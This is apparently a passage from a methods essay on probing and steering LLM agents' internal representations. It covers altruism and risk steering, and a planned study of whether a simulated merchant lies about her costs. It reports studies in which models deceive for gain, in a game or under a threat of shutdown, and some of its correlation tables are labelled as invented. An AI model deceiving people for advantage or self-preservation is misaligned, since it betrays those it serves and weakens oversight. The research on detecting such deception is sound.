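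Ma chose the projection to avoid side effects on the model's style and reasoning, which is a sensible aim, but the resulting intervention pushes the model towards or away from giving, and gender determines only the size and sign of the push. Ma describes the vectors injected for different variables as orthogonal (at right angles), but the formula makes them parallel. Ma also reports that only the gender coefficient was significantly affected in 284 of the 320 significant cases. That result can't show that the method isolated gender if it would use the same direction for age.

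The experiment can still test whether a push along the decision vector makes the model give more often, by comparing the overall share of trials with a gift at each dose. If the share didn't change, the result would be hard to interpret. Ma found that the gender vector contributed very little along the decision vector, so even thirty times its projection may have been too weak to matter. Adding the full decision vector would serve as a positive control. If that changed nothing either, the dose or the code might be wrong.

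### A vector that moves generosity both ways

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence from the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model. The researchers compared prompts that differed in one word, which described the decision-maker as generous or selfish. The model gave away 49.1% of its money as a generous player, 22.1% as a selfish one and 46.4% when the prompt used neither word. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to select 2,048 features whose activations differed in the same direction across nine such pairs of prompts.

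The researchers began with activation patching, which copies selected activations from one run into another. Because the copied values come from a real prompt, patching is less likely than strong steering to push a feature outside its usual range. The most influential features were those more active in multi-step reasoning than in simple judgements. Copying their values from a run with the selfish prompt into a run with the generous prompt reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points. Patching the same number of features chosen at random from the rest of the 2,048 reduced it by 0.6 points. This control is useful, but a stricter one would also match how much the activations changed.

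The researchers then combined the feature differences into a steering vector and applied it with the neutral prompt. The model gave more as the dose increased, moving towards an equal split with positive doses and towards giving nothing with negative ones. The vector also worked in games that the researchers had not used to build it. When the model could entrust money to another player who might return some of it, it invested 16.4% without steering, 43.2% with a positive dose and 2.8% with a negative one. Its answers to three short mathematical puzzles hardly changed.

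This is much closer to a graded and specific response. But in every game the model had to answer with a number, and positive steering made that number larger, so a vector for larger numbers might have the same effect. The puzzles are only weak evidence against this explanation, because each has a single right answer and the model may be too sure of it for moderate steering to change its response. The number also stopped rising near an equal split, which suggests that the vector does more than favor larger numbers. A better test would ask the model how much it wants to keep, so that a more generous player has to name a smaller number.

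The investment result also mixes two constructs. A player may invest more out of generosity or because it expects the partner to return the money, and only the second is trust in the usual sense. Sun and Zhang built separate vectors for the model's own altruism and for the altruism it expects from others. The vector for expected altruism had more effect on the model's predictions of what another player would do. If steering with that vector raised investments but left gifts in the dictator game unchanged, that would be good evidence that the investments measure trust.

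### Prompts, features and probes compared

Researchers could also change an agent's disposition by rewriting its prompt, which is much easier. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, compared prompting with two kinds of steering in Llama-3.3-70B. One raised the activity of autoencoder features, and the other pushed activations along a trained probe's direction.

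In their lottery, the model chose between 50 tokens for certain and a 50% chance of a reward that the researchers varied, starting well below 50 tokens. At a reward of 100 tokens, the two options have the same expected value. The researchers recorded the reward at which 40 agents switched to the gamble. Switching at a lower reward means a greater willingness to take risks.

| Intervention | Reward at which agents switch to the gamble |
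|---|---|
| None | about 125 |
| Prompt describing the agent as "barely" risk-taking | no change |
| Prompt describing it as "slightly" risk-taking | 20–25 |
| Two risk features, moderate strength | from about 75 |
| The same features, greater strength | 65–70 |
| Probe direction at various doses | about 30 to 200 |
| Six worked examples with reasoning | 97–101, however many examples took the gamble |

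Fan and colleagues conclude that simple prompts had all-or-nothing effects, while features allowed finer control. The contrast is large, but "barely" and "slightly" aren't doses on a common scale, and two feature strengths are few for a dose-response curve. The probe result is stronger because it covers a wide range in both directions. Its average error of about 2 tokens from the target is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers searched for the dose that would produce each target.

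The worked examples also ran on a different installation of the model, where the unsteered switching point was near 100 rather than 125. Part of the difference between methods may therefore come from the software and its settings.

It is also unclear whether the lottery probe learned to detect risk-taking or large rewards. The researchers trained it on the model's choices at different rewards and labelled every gamble as high risk-taking, but the model gambled mainly when the reward was large. If the probe detects large rewards, steering would make the model behave as if more money were at stake, which would also lower the switching point. Training the probe only on choices near one reward, where the model sometimes gambles and sometimes doesn't, would help to separate risk-taking from reward size.

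Prompting worked better than steering in the ultimatum game. A proposer offers the model part of 100 tokens, and if the model refuses, both get nothing. With six worked examples with reasoning in the prompt, the lowest offer the model accepted fell from about 40 tokens to 10 as the share of examples showing acceptance rose from none to all. Fan and colleagues therefore say that the advantage of steering depends on the construct. In a creativity task about uses for a brick, asking the model to reason first raised its rating by 1.52 points, while boosting three creativity features lowered it by 0.23.

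### Does accepting a low offer show altruism?

Fan and colleagues trained their altruism probe on accepted offers labelled "high altruism" and rejected offers labelled "low altruism". But a responder who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, because refusing earns nothing. The table shows how a responder would act on each of three simple motives alone.

| The player cares about | Gift in the dictator game | Lowest offer accepted in the ultimatum game |
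|---|---|---|
| Its own money | Nothing | Almost nothing |
| The other player's gain | A substantial amount | Almost nothing |
| Equal shares | Half | Close to half |

Accepting a low offer could reflect either altruism or self-interest. The dictator game can separate the two because giving leaves the giver with less. If the probe measures altruism, steering along it should also increase gifts in this game, where the recipient can't refuse.

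A steering vector can have a real, graded effect and still be misnamed. The vector that Zhang and colleagues tested increased gifts, but it also raised the lowest offer the model would accept in the ultimatum game. Under Fan and colleagues' labelling, altruism would lower that minimum. A preference for equal shares fits both results better than altruism does, and Zhang and colleagues describe the direction as "generous or fairness-oriented".

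The probe's scores give another reason to doubt that it measures altruism. Fan and colleagues report that accepted offers scored higher than rejected ones, as expected from the labels. But the average score also rose when steering made the model demand more before accepting. If a high score means altruism, and altruism means accepting low offers, the average should have fallen. The researchers treat the scores as confirmation that the probe captures real variation in preferences. It may, but the rise needs an explanation before the score can be read as altruism.

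The autoencoder found other features active during the game, and the most active ones concerned payoffs, cooperation and offers. A less active one was labeled "Descriptions of experimental procedures and participant tasks in research studies". Its activity is unsurprising, since the prompt told the model that it was taking part in an economic experiment called the Ultimatum Game.

Steering could test whether recognising an experiment changes what an agent does. A researcher could turn down the feature that seems to represent this recognition, leave the prompt unchanged and see whether the model accepts different offers. If turning down other equally active features has less effect, recognition probably influences the choice. The researcher would also need to check the feature's label, because the feature might respond to any formal set of instructions.

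### Validity inside the model and in society

Ma distinguishes two kinds of validity in steering studies. Internal representational validity means that a construct corresponds to a direction in the model that affects its computations. External sociological validity means that the model's behaviour corresponds to people's behaviour. Ma claims only the first and states that the second requires comparisons with human data.

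An internal cause of a decision and a match with human behavior can each occur without the other. A model might have an activation direction for gender that makes female personas more generous, even if men and women in the population under study give the same amounts. A simulation can also match a human total for the wrong reasons, as the network study did when most of its players chose at random. Testing for an internal cause resembles Borsboom's requirement that an attribute cause the score. By this standard, Ma showed that activations differ between male and female personas, but not that the difference affects giving.

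For researchers who also want external validity, Ma recommends comparing steered results with human data and choosing the interventions that match best, while treating the match as an approximate calibration. Some of the 1,891 interventions will match by luck, so any chosen intervention would need to match again in a new run and match human data from a different experiment.

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) suggests adding steering vectors for traits such as political conservatism, or even random vectors, to make simulated people more varied. This might help with agents as alike as those in the network study. But the paper cites work in which steering was of limited use, had harmful side effects or generalised poorly to new settings. A steering strength that produces a realistic spread of cooperation in one game might therefore have a different effect in a market.

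Neither Ma nor Fan and colleagues used a game master, and the other player in their games existed only as part of the prompt. In a Concordia market, steering could also affect other characters' replies, which would then become part of Maeve's next prompt. If the game master runs on the same model, researchers would have to apply the vector only when the model generates Maeve's actions. Otherwise they might make the game master more generous too, and the simulation might record a sale that her customer would have refused.

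## Combining behavioural scores and internal measurements in one study

No published study appears to have read or steered the activations of agents in a Concordia simulation, though several come close. Fan and colleagues steered agents in tasks without a game master, and Yan and colleagues used the activations of a model to study Diplomacy games it hadn't played. *Lying to Win* (2026) reports that a threat of shutdown made two of three models deceive in a game of 20 Questions, but leaves linking this behaviour to activations for future work.

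The nearest match is a game in *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026). Four agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth most to an agent that has the room to itself, and the fourth is a death room that only one agent can identify. The researchers scored that agent's messages and moves for deception and also steered its activations. But a Minecraft game engine determined what happened, so no narrating model mediated between the agents.

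The agent Maeve Parsnipvale claims to have paid two coins per apple, but the ledger shows one. Researchers could combine behavioural scores and internal measurements to find out whether she intends to mislead her customer or is mistaken.

### What Maeve knows

To make the question answerable, we can say that Maeve intends to mislead if the model represents her real cost but states a different one because doing so could bring a better price. This working definition doesn't require anything like a human purpose, but it excludes false statements made out of ignorance.

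KnownLieBench, the benchmark in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), includes a check that the model isn't simply ignorant of the truth. Before a model serves a customer, it answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed, and only the cases it gets right count towards the deception score. The model is then given either a business incentive to deny the claim or an explicit instruction to lie. With customers who started out distrustful, Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 9.4% of cases with the incentive alone and in 87.5% with the instruction. Maeve's prompt should therefore give her a reason to lie without telling her to, because otherwise the study will mostly measure obedience.

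A model that knows the cost before the haggling starts may have lost track of it by the sixth round. The researcher can save the run just after Maeve's claim, ask a copy of her what she paid, and discard the copy so that the question never enters Maeve's memory. If the copy answers "one", forgetting becomes a poor explanation, though it isn't ruled out, because a direct question may lead the model to look up a figure it hadn't used while haggling.

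The study also needs many merchants, because a correlation can't be computed from one. Suppose it has 200, all running on the same open model, with different debts, temperaments, customers and costs. Some of them really did pay two coins, so the word "two" is not in itself a sign of lying. Each merchant's scores are averages over ten runs.

Using different models instead of different merchants would risk the problem Kearns found, where scores across models mainly reflect model size. The sample would also be small. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), for example, correlates questionnaire scores across 25 models. An observed correlation of 0.45 has a 95% interval of about 0.07 to 0.72 with 25 models, compared with 0.33 to 0.55 with 200 merchants.

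### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

A high deception score might only mean that a merchant haggles aggressively. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, devised a way to check for this confusion. They pointed out that every test score reflects both the trait the test is meant to measure and the method it uses. To separate the two, a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and puts all the correlations into one table.

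Maeve's study could measure two constructs by three methods.

| Method | Intent to mislead | Hard bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Coded behaviour | How often the merchant overstates the cost in the ledger | How much of the bargaining range she still demands in her last offer |
| Self-report | A discarded copy rates how much she wanted the customer to believe a false cost | A discarded copy rates how hard she pushed for a high price |
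| Probe | Score from a probe trained on honest and deceptive statements in other settings | Score from a probe trained on firm and yielding offers, all of them honest |

The probes have to be trained on data from other settings, because if the first probe were trained to predict which merchants overstate their costs, it would agree with the behavioural score by construction. If a language model extracts the stated costs from the conversation, it should belong to a different family from the merchants' model. Similarly, judges in the study of 25 models were not allowed to rate models from their own provider.

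The correlations below are invented. Bold figures compare the same construct across two methods, and figures in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Intent, behaviour | Bargaining, behaviour | Intent, self-report | Bargaining, self-report | Intent, probe | Bargaining, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent, behaviour | (0.85) | | | | | |
| Bargaining, behaviour | 0.35 | (0.90) | | | | |
| Intent, self-report | **0.45** | 0.24 | (0.80) | | | |
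| Bargaining, self-report | 0.22 | **0.50** | 0.62 | (0.82) | | |
| Intent, probe | **0.60** | 0.26 | **0.42** | 0.23 | (0.92) | |
| Bargaining, probe | 0.28 | **0.58** | 0.25 | **0.46** | 0.40 | (0.90) |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. The bold figures should be clearly above zero, and here they range from 0.42 to 0.60. Each should also exceed the correlations between measures that share neither construct nor method, the highest of which is 0.28.

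The next requirement, which is harder to meet, is that two measures of the same construct should correlate more strongly than measures of different constructs that share a method. Behaviour and the probes meet this requirement when compared with each other, because their correlations for the same construct (0.60 and 0.58) are higher than the correlations between different constructs within each method (0.35 and 0.40). Self-report does not, because its two ratings correlate at 0.62, more strongly than either correlates with any other measure. Merchants who admit to misleading the customer also tend to say that they pushed hard, whatever they did, so the ratings partly measure a general readiness to agree with such statements.

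The last requirement is that the constructs should correlate in the same pattern whichever method measures them. Two constructs give only one correlation per method, so there is no pattern to compare. Adding carelessness with numbers as a third construct would make this requirement testable. It would also help with the main question, since a mistaken merchant should show carelessness.

A probe that measured only itself would produce a different set of figures (again invented).

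| Correlation | Probes work | Both probes detect a heated tone |
|---|---|---|
| Intent probe with bargaining probe | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Intent probe with overstated costs | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Intent probe with price demanded | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Bargaining probe with price demanded | 0.58 | 0.27 |

In the right-hand column, the intent probe predicts hard bargaining as well as it predicts false claims. Its high reliability would not show this problem, because a probe that detects a heated tone can also give very consistent scores.

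Campbell and Fiske found similarly poor results when they reanalysed a 1934 study that measured schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. Ratings of different traits correlated between 0.63 and 0.78, almost as high as the ratings' reliabilities, apparently because classmates had formed one overall impression of each child. But the two measures of courtesy correlated at only 0.13, and the two measures of honesty at 0.12.

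Language models' self-reports show signs of the same problem. *Don't Ask* (2026) compares models' numerical ratings of their own states with probes for those states. In four of six pairs of concepts, the correlation between the probes could not explain the correlation between the ratings, which was either stronger or in the opposite direction.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, applied the matrix to simulated people. They measured six personality facets by questionnaire, by choices in scenarios and by free answers that a language model scored. Across three datasets, scores for the same facet from different methods agreed more than scores for different facets in 68%, 75% and 63% of the tests. They warn that some of this agreement may come from the shared style of the model that produced all three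 kinds of answer. Maeve's study has the same weakness. A probe differs more from a questionnaire than a second questionnaire would, but it still measures the model that wrote the lines in her study.

### Measurement error in the matrix

Raw correlations also mix the relation between two constructs with random error in measuring them, as Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, point out. The classic correction divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

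$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

This gives $0.62/\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.82} = 0.77$ for the two self-reports and $0.45/\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.80} = 0.55$ for intent measured by behaviour and self-report. The self-reports therefore still fail after the correction for noise. Marsh and colleagues also use several indicators for each measure, estimate the error-free correlations in one statistical model, and test each requirement formally. Formal tests matter for close comparisons because, with 200 merchants, a difference between 0.45 and 0.35 could easily be chance.

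Even a perfect matrix would leave the question about Maeve open. If she overstates her costs because she is confused, and the probe detects any mismatch between the ledger and her words, the behavioural score and the probe will agree closely even though she doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The matrix can show that two methods measure the same specific thing, but the study needs experiments to identify it.

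### Which model call to record

A single turn in Concordia can take many model calls, some made by Maeve's components and some by the game master, whereas a chat reply usually takes one. The main measurement should come from the acting call, in which Maeve's acting component produces the words the customer hears.

But the decision to lie may have come earlier. If a planning component has already written "Tell him the apples cost two coins", the acting call may mostly copy the figure. The researcher should save every call Maeve's components make, but name the acting call in advance as the one whose score counts. Otherwise, searching six calls and forty layers will turn up a high score somewhere. Replacing the plan with a neutral sentence and rerunning the acting call would show where the decision arises. If Maeve then quotes her real cost, the planning call is the better place to look for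 intent.

Where in the call the measurement is taken also affects the score. In AgentDecept, Zhang and colleagues scored only the tokens the assistant wrote and took the highest score in each run. This avoids directly scoring the user's words and the tools' output, but a merchant who talks longer has more chances to produce a high score. Averaging over her statement or scoring at a fixed position would avoid that.

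A small pilot in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* shows the risk of measuring a model's activations too late. The researchers translated the activations of two open models into a preference for "yes" over "no" on whether a customer was entitled to something. At the customer's question, this preference was similar whether the prompt asked for honesty or told the model to deny the claim. Under the deceptive prompt, it fell only at the first token of the answer, when the model may simply have been preparing to say "no". The paper warns against treating the signal as belief or intent.

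For Maeve, the best place to take the reading is probably the end of the prompt, before she has written anything. A reading just before the word "two" might detect only the coming word. The merchants who paid two coins provide a check, because they say the same word honestly and should have low scores.

### Keeping the game master out of the measurement

If the game master runs on the same model as Maeve, recording becomes harder as well as steering, because a program that saves activations from every call will also save the game master's. Labelling each call by its source solves the recording problem. Running the game master and the customers on another model is safer. Casey and colleagues did something similar when they ran the informed agent on Qwen3.6-27B and the other three agents on Gemma 4 31B.

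The narration is harder to keep out. *Doing Things with Words* describes observations, actions and event statements in Concordia as all being English text. If the game master writes, "Maeve lies about what she paid," that sentence enters her memory and then her next prompt. A probe for deception may respond to it even when it scores only the tokens she writes.

The simplest remedy is to require event statements to report what people said and did without judging whether their claims were true. The researcher can test how much narration matters by taking an honest merchant's saved prompt and changing "Maeve says she paid two coins" to "Maeve lies that she paid two coins". If this raises the probe's score by as much as the gap between honest and deceptive merchants, the probe is useless in this simulation. As a further safeguard, the researcher could analyse only each merchant's first claim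 about her costs, before anyone has commented on it.

Long histories may make a probe's scores drift gradually over the rounds. The Concordia simulations in *ID-RAG* (2025) covered only seven time steps with five agents, but the researchers chose models that could take in 128,000 tokens. Agents retrieved 25 memories at a time, and a generated component could add as many as 1,000 tokens. The activations in such a prompt may be quite different from those for the short statements a probe was trained on, so its scores could rise or fall even if the merchants' honesty doesn't change.

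To detect drift, the researcher could insert scripted statements into saved runs from early and late rounds. Half would be true and half would be false for a known reason. If true statements score 0.2 in round one and 0.5 in round ten, a fixed alarm threshold of 0.4 would flag every honest merchant as deceptive by round ten. Training the probe on examples with long histories would be better than correcting the threshold afterwards, because the probe may also be worse at separating true statements from false ones in later rounds.

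### Removing the reason to lie

The main control keeps Maeve's role instruction, "a shrewd merchant who wants to earn as much as she can", but removes what she could gain by lying. The customer mentions that the wholesaler has shown him Maeve's invoice. She can still bargain hard, and nobody has reminded her of the figure, but lying about what she paid will no longer help her. This is better than fixing the price, which would also remove the gain from lying but would end the haggling, so a drop in the probe's score might have nothing to do with honesty.

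| Explanation | Overstated costs once the customer has seen the invoice | Score of the intent probe |
|---|---|---|
| Maeve misleads for gain | Fall | Falls |
| Maeve is mistaken about the cost | Stay the same | Low in both conditions |
| The probe detects her role instruction | May fall or stay the same | High in both conditions |

Suppose merchants overstate their costs in 42% of the original runs and in 6% of those with the invoice (invented figures). The incentive then accounts for the difference of 36 percentage points, and the remaining 6% may be errors or habit. The direction of the errors is also informative, because merchants who misremember should understate their costs about as often as they overstate them, unless they confuse the cost with the asking price.

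The researcher should also watch for other forms of deception. In one version of Four Bridges, Casey and colleagues told all the agents that one of them knew which room was deadly. Deception fell sharply in six of eight models, from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the number of runs classified as deceptive because of outright false statements rose from 1 to 42, mostly because informed agents denied knowing which room was deadly. Maeve might similarly stop inflating her costs and start claiming that she never keeps records.

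### A steering test with a fixed prediction

Steering can then test whether the direction the probe reads affects what Maeve says. The researcher would use a pilot sample to choose the layer and the dose, write down the prediction, and run the test once on new merchants. Choosing from many layers and doses after seeing the results would repeat the problem with Ma's 1,891 interventions, some of which were bound to look successful.

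Researchers might predict that subtracting the intent direction during Maeve's calls will at least halve the rate of overstated costs, and that adding it will raise the rate. They might also predict that the price she demands will move by less than a tenth of the bargaining range, that random vectors of the same length will have less than a quarter of the effect, and that a discarded copy will still give the right cost when asked. The exact thresholds are a matter of judgement, but researchers have to write them down before the test.

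Two findings give some reason to expect an effect. Li and colleagues report that intervening on their early signal made their agent more honest. In Four Bridges, the Qwen agent deceived in 86% of runs without steering, and in 67%, 35%, 4% and 0% of runs at four increasing strengths of an honesty vector.

The same experiment shows why the prediction has to cover bargaining. Without steering, the agent had a food room to itself in 80% of runs, compared with only 27% at the greatest steering strength. Casey and colleagues think this happened because the agent was honest, which let the others act on its warnings before it had claimed a room, though they can't rule out that steering reduced its ability somewhat. An honest merchant may also earn less. The study should therefore score the price Maeve demands, which reflects her own conduct more directly than the price she gets. Casey and colleagues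 also found in testing that stronger steering made the agent's private notes more repetitive when they had no length limit, so the study should check Maeve's text for damage.

The behavioural and internal results may disagree. If the merchants stop making false claims once the customer has seen the invoice, but steering changes nothing, there is still good behavioural evidence that they misstate their costs for gain. The probe would then be detecting something that accompanies these lies without causing them. If steering works but the merchants make false claims whether or not the customer has seen the invoice, the direction influences false claims in general, and it would be premature to call it intent to mislead.

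### Limits of access

Many simulations use closed models, whose activations outsiders can't read or steer without the developer's help. *ID-RAG* ran its agents on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-7B, and an outside researcher could have probed only Qwen2.5-7B. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* scores the behaviour of 18 models but reads the activations of only two.

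Casey and colleagues had to make a similar change, measuring deception in eight frontier models but using Qwen for the steering tests. The other agents and the hosting also changed, so the researchers don't treat the rates as comparable. Their steering results show that an honesty vector can work in Qwen, but not that it would have stopped Claude Opus 5, which deceived in every run of the original game.

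Researchers can't simply move a probe to another model either. Ma notes that they have to estimate steering vectors again for each model and layer, and the same is true of a probe's weights. The knowledge check, the invoice control and the coded scores still work with a closed model. If its merchants respond to the invoice as the open model's merchants do, the two models may lie for similar reasons, but the behavioural match alone can't show that the same kind of internal state produces the lies.
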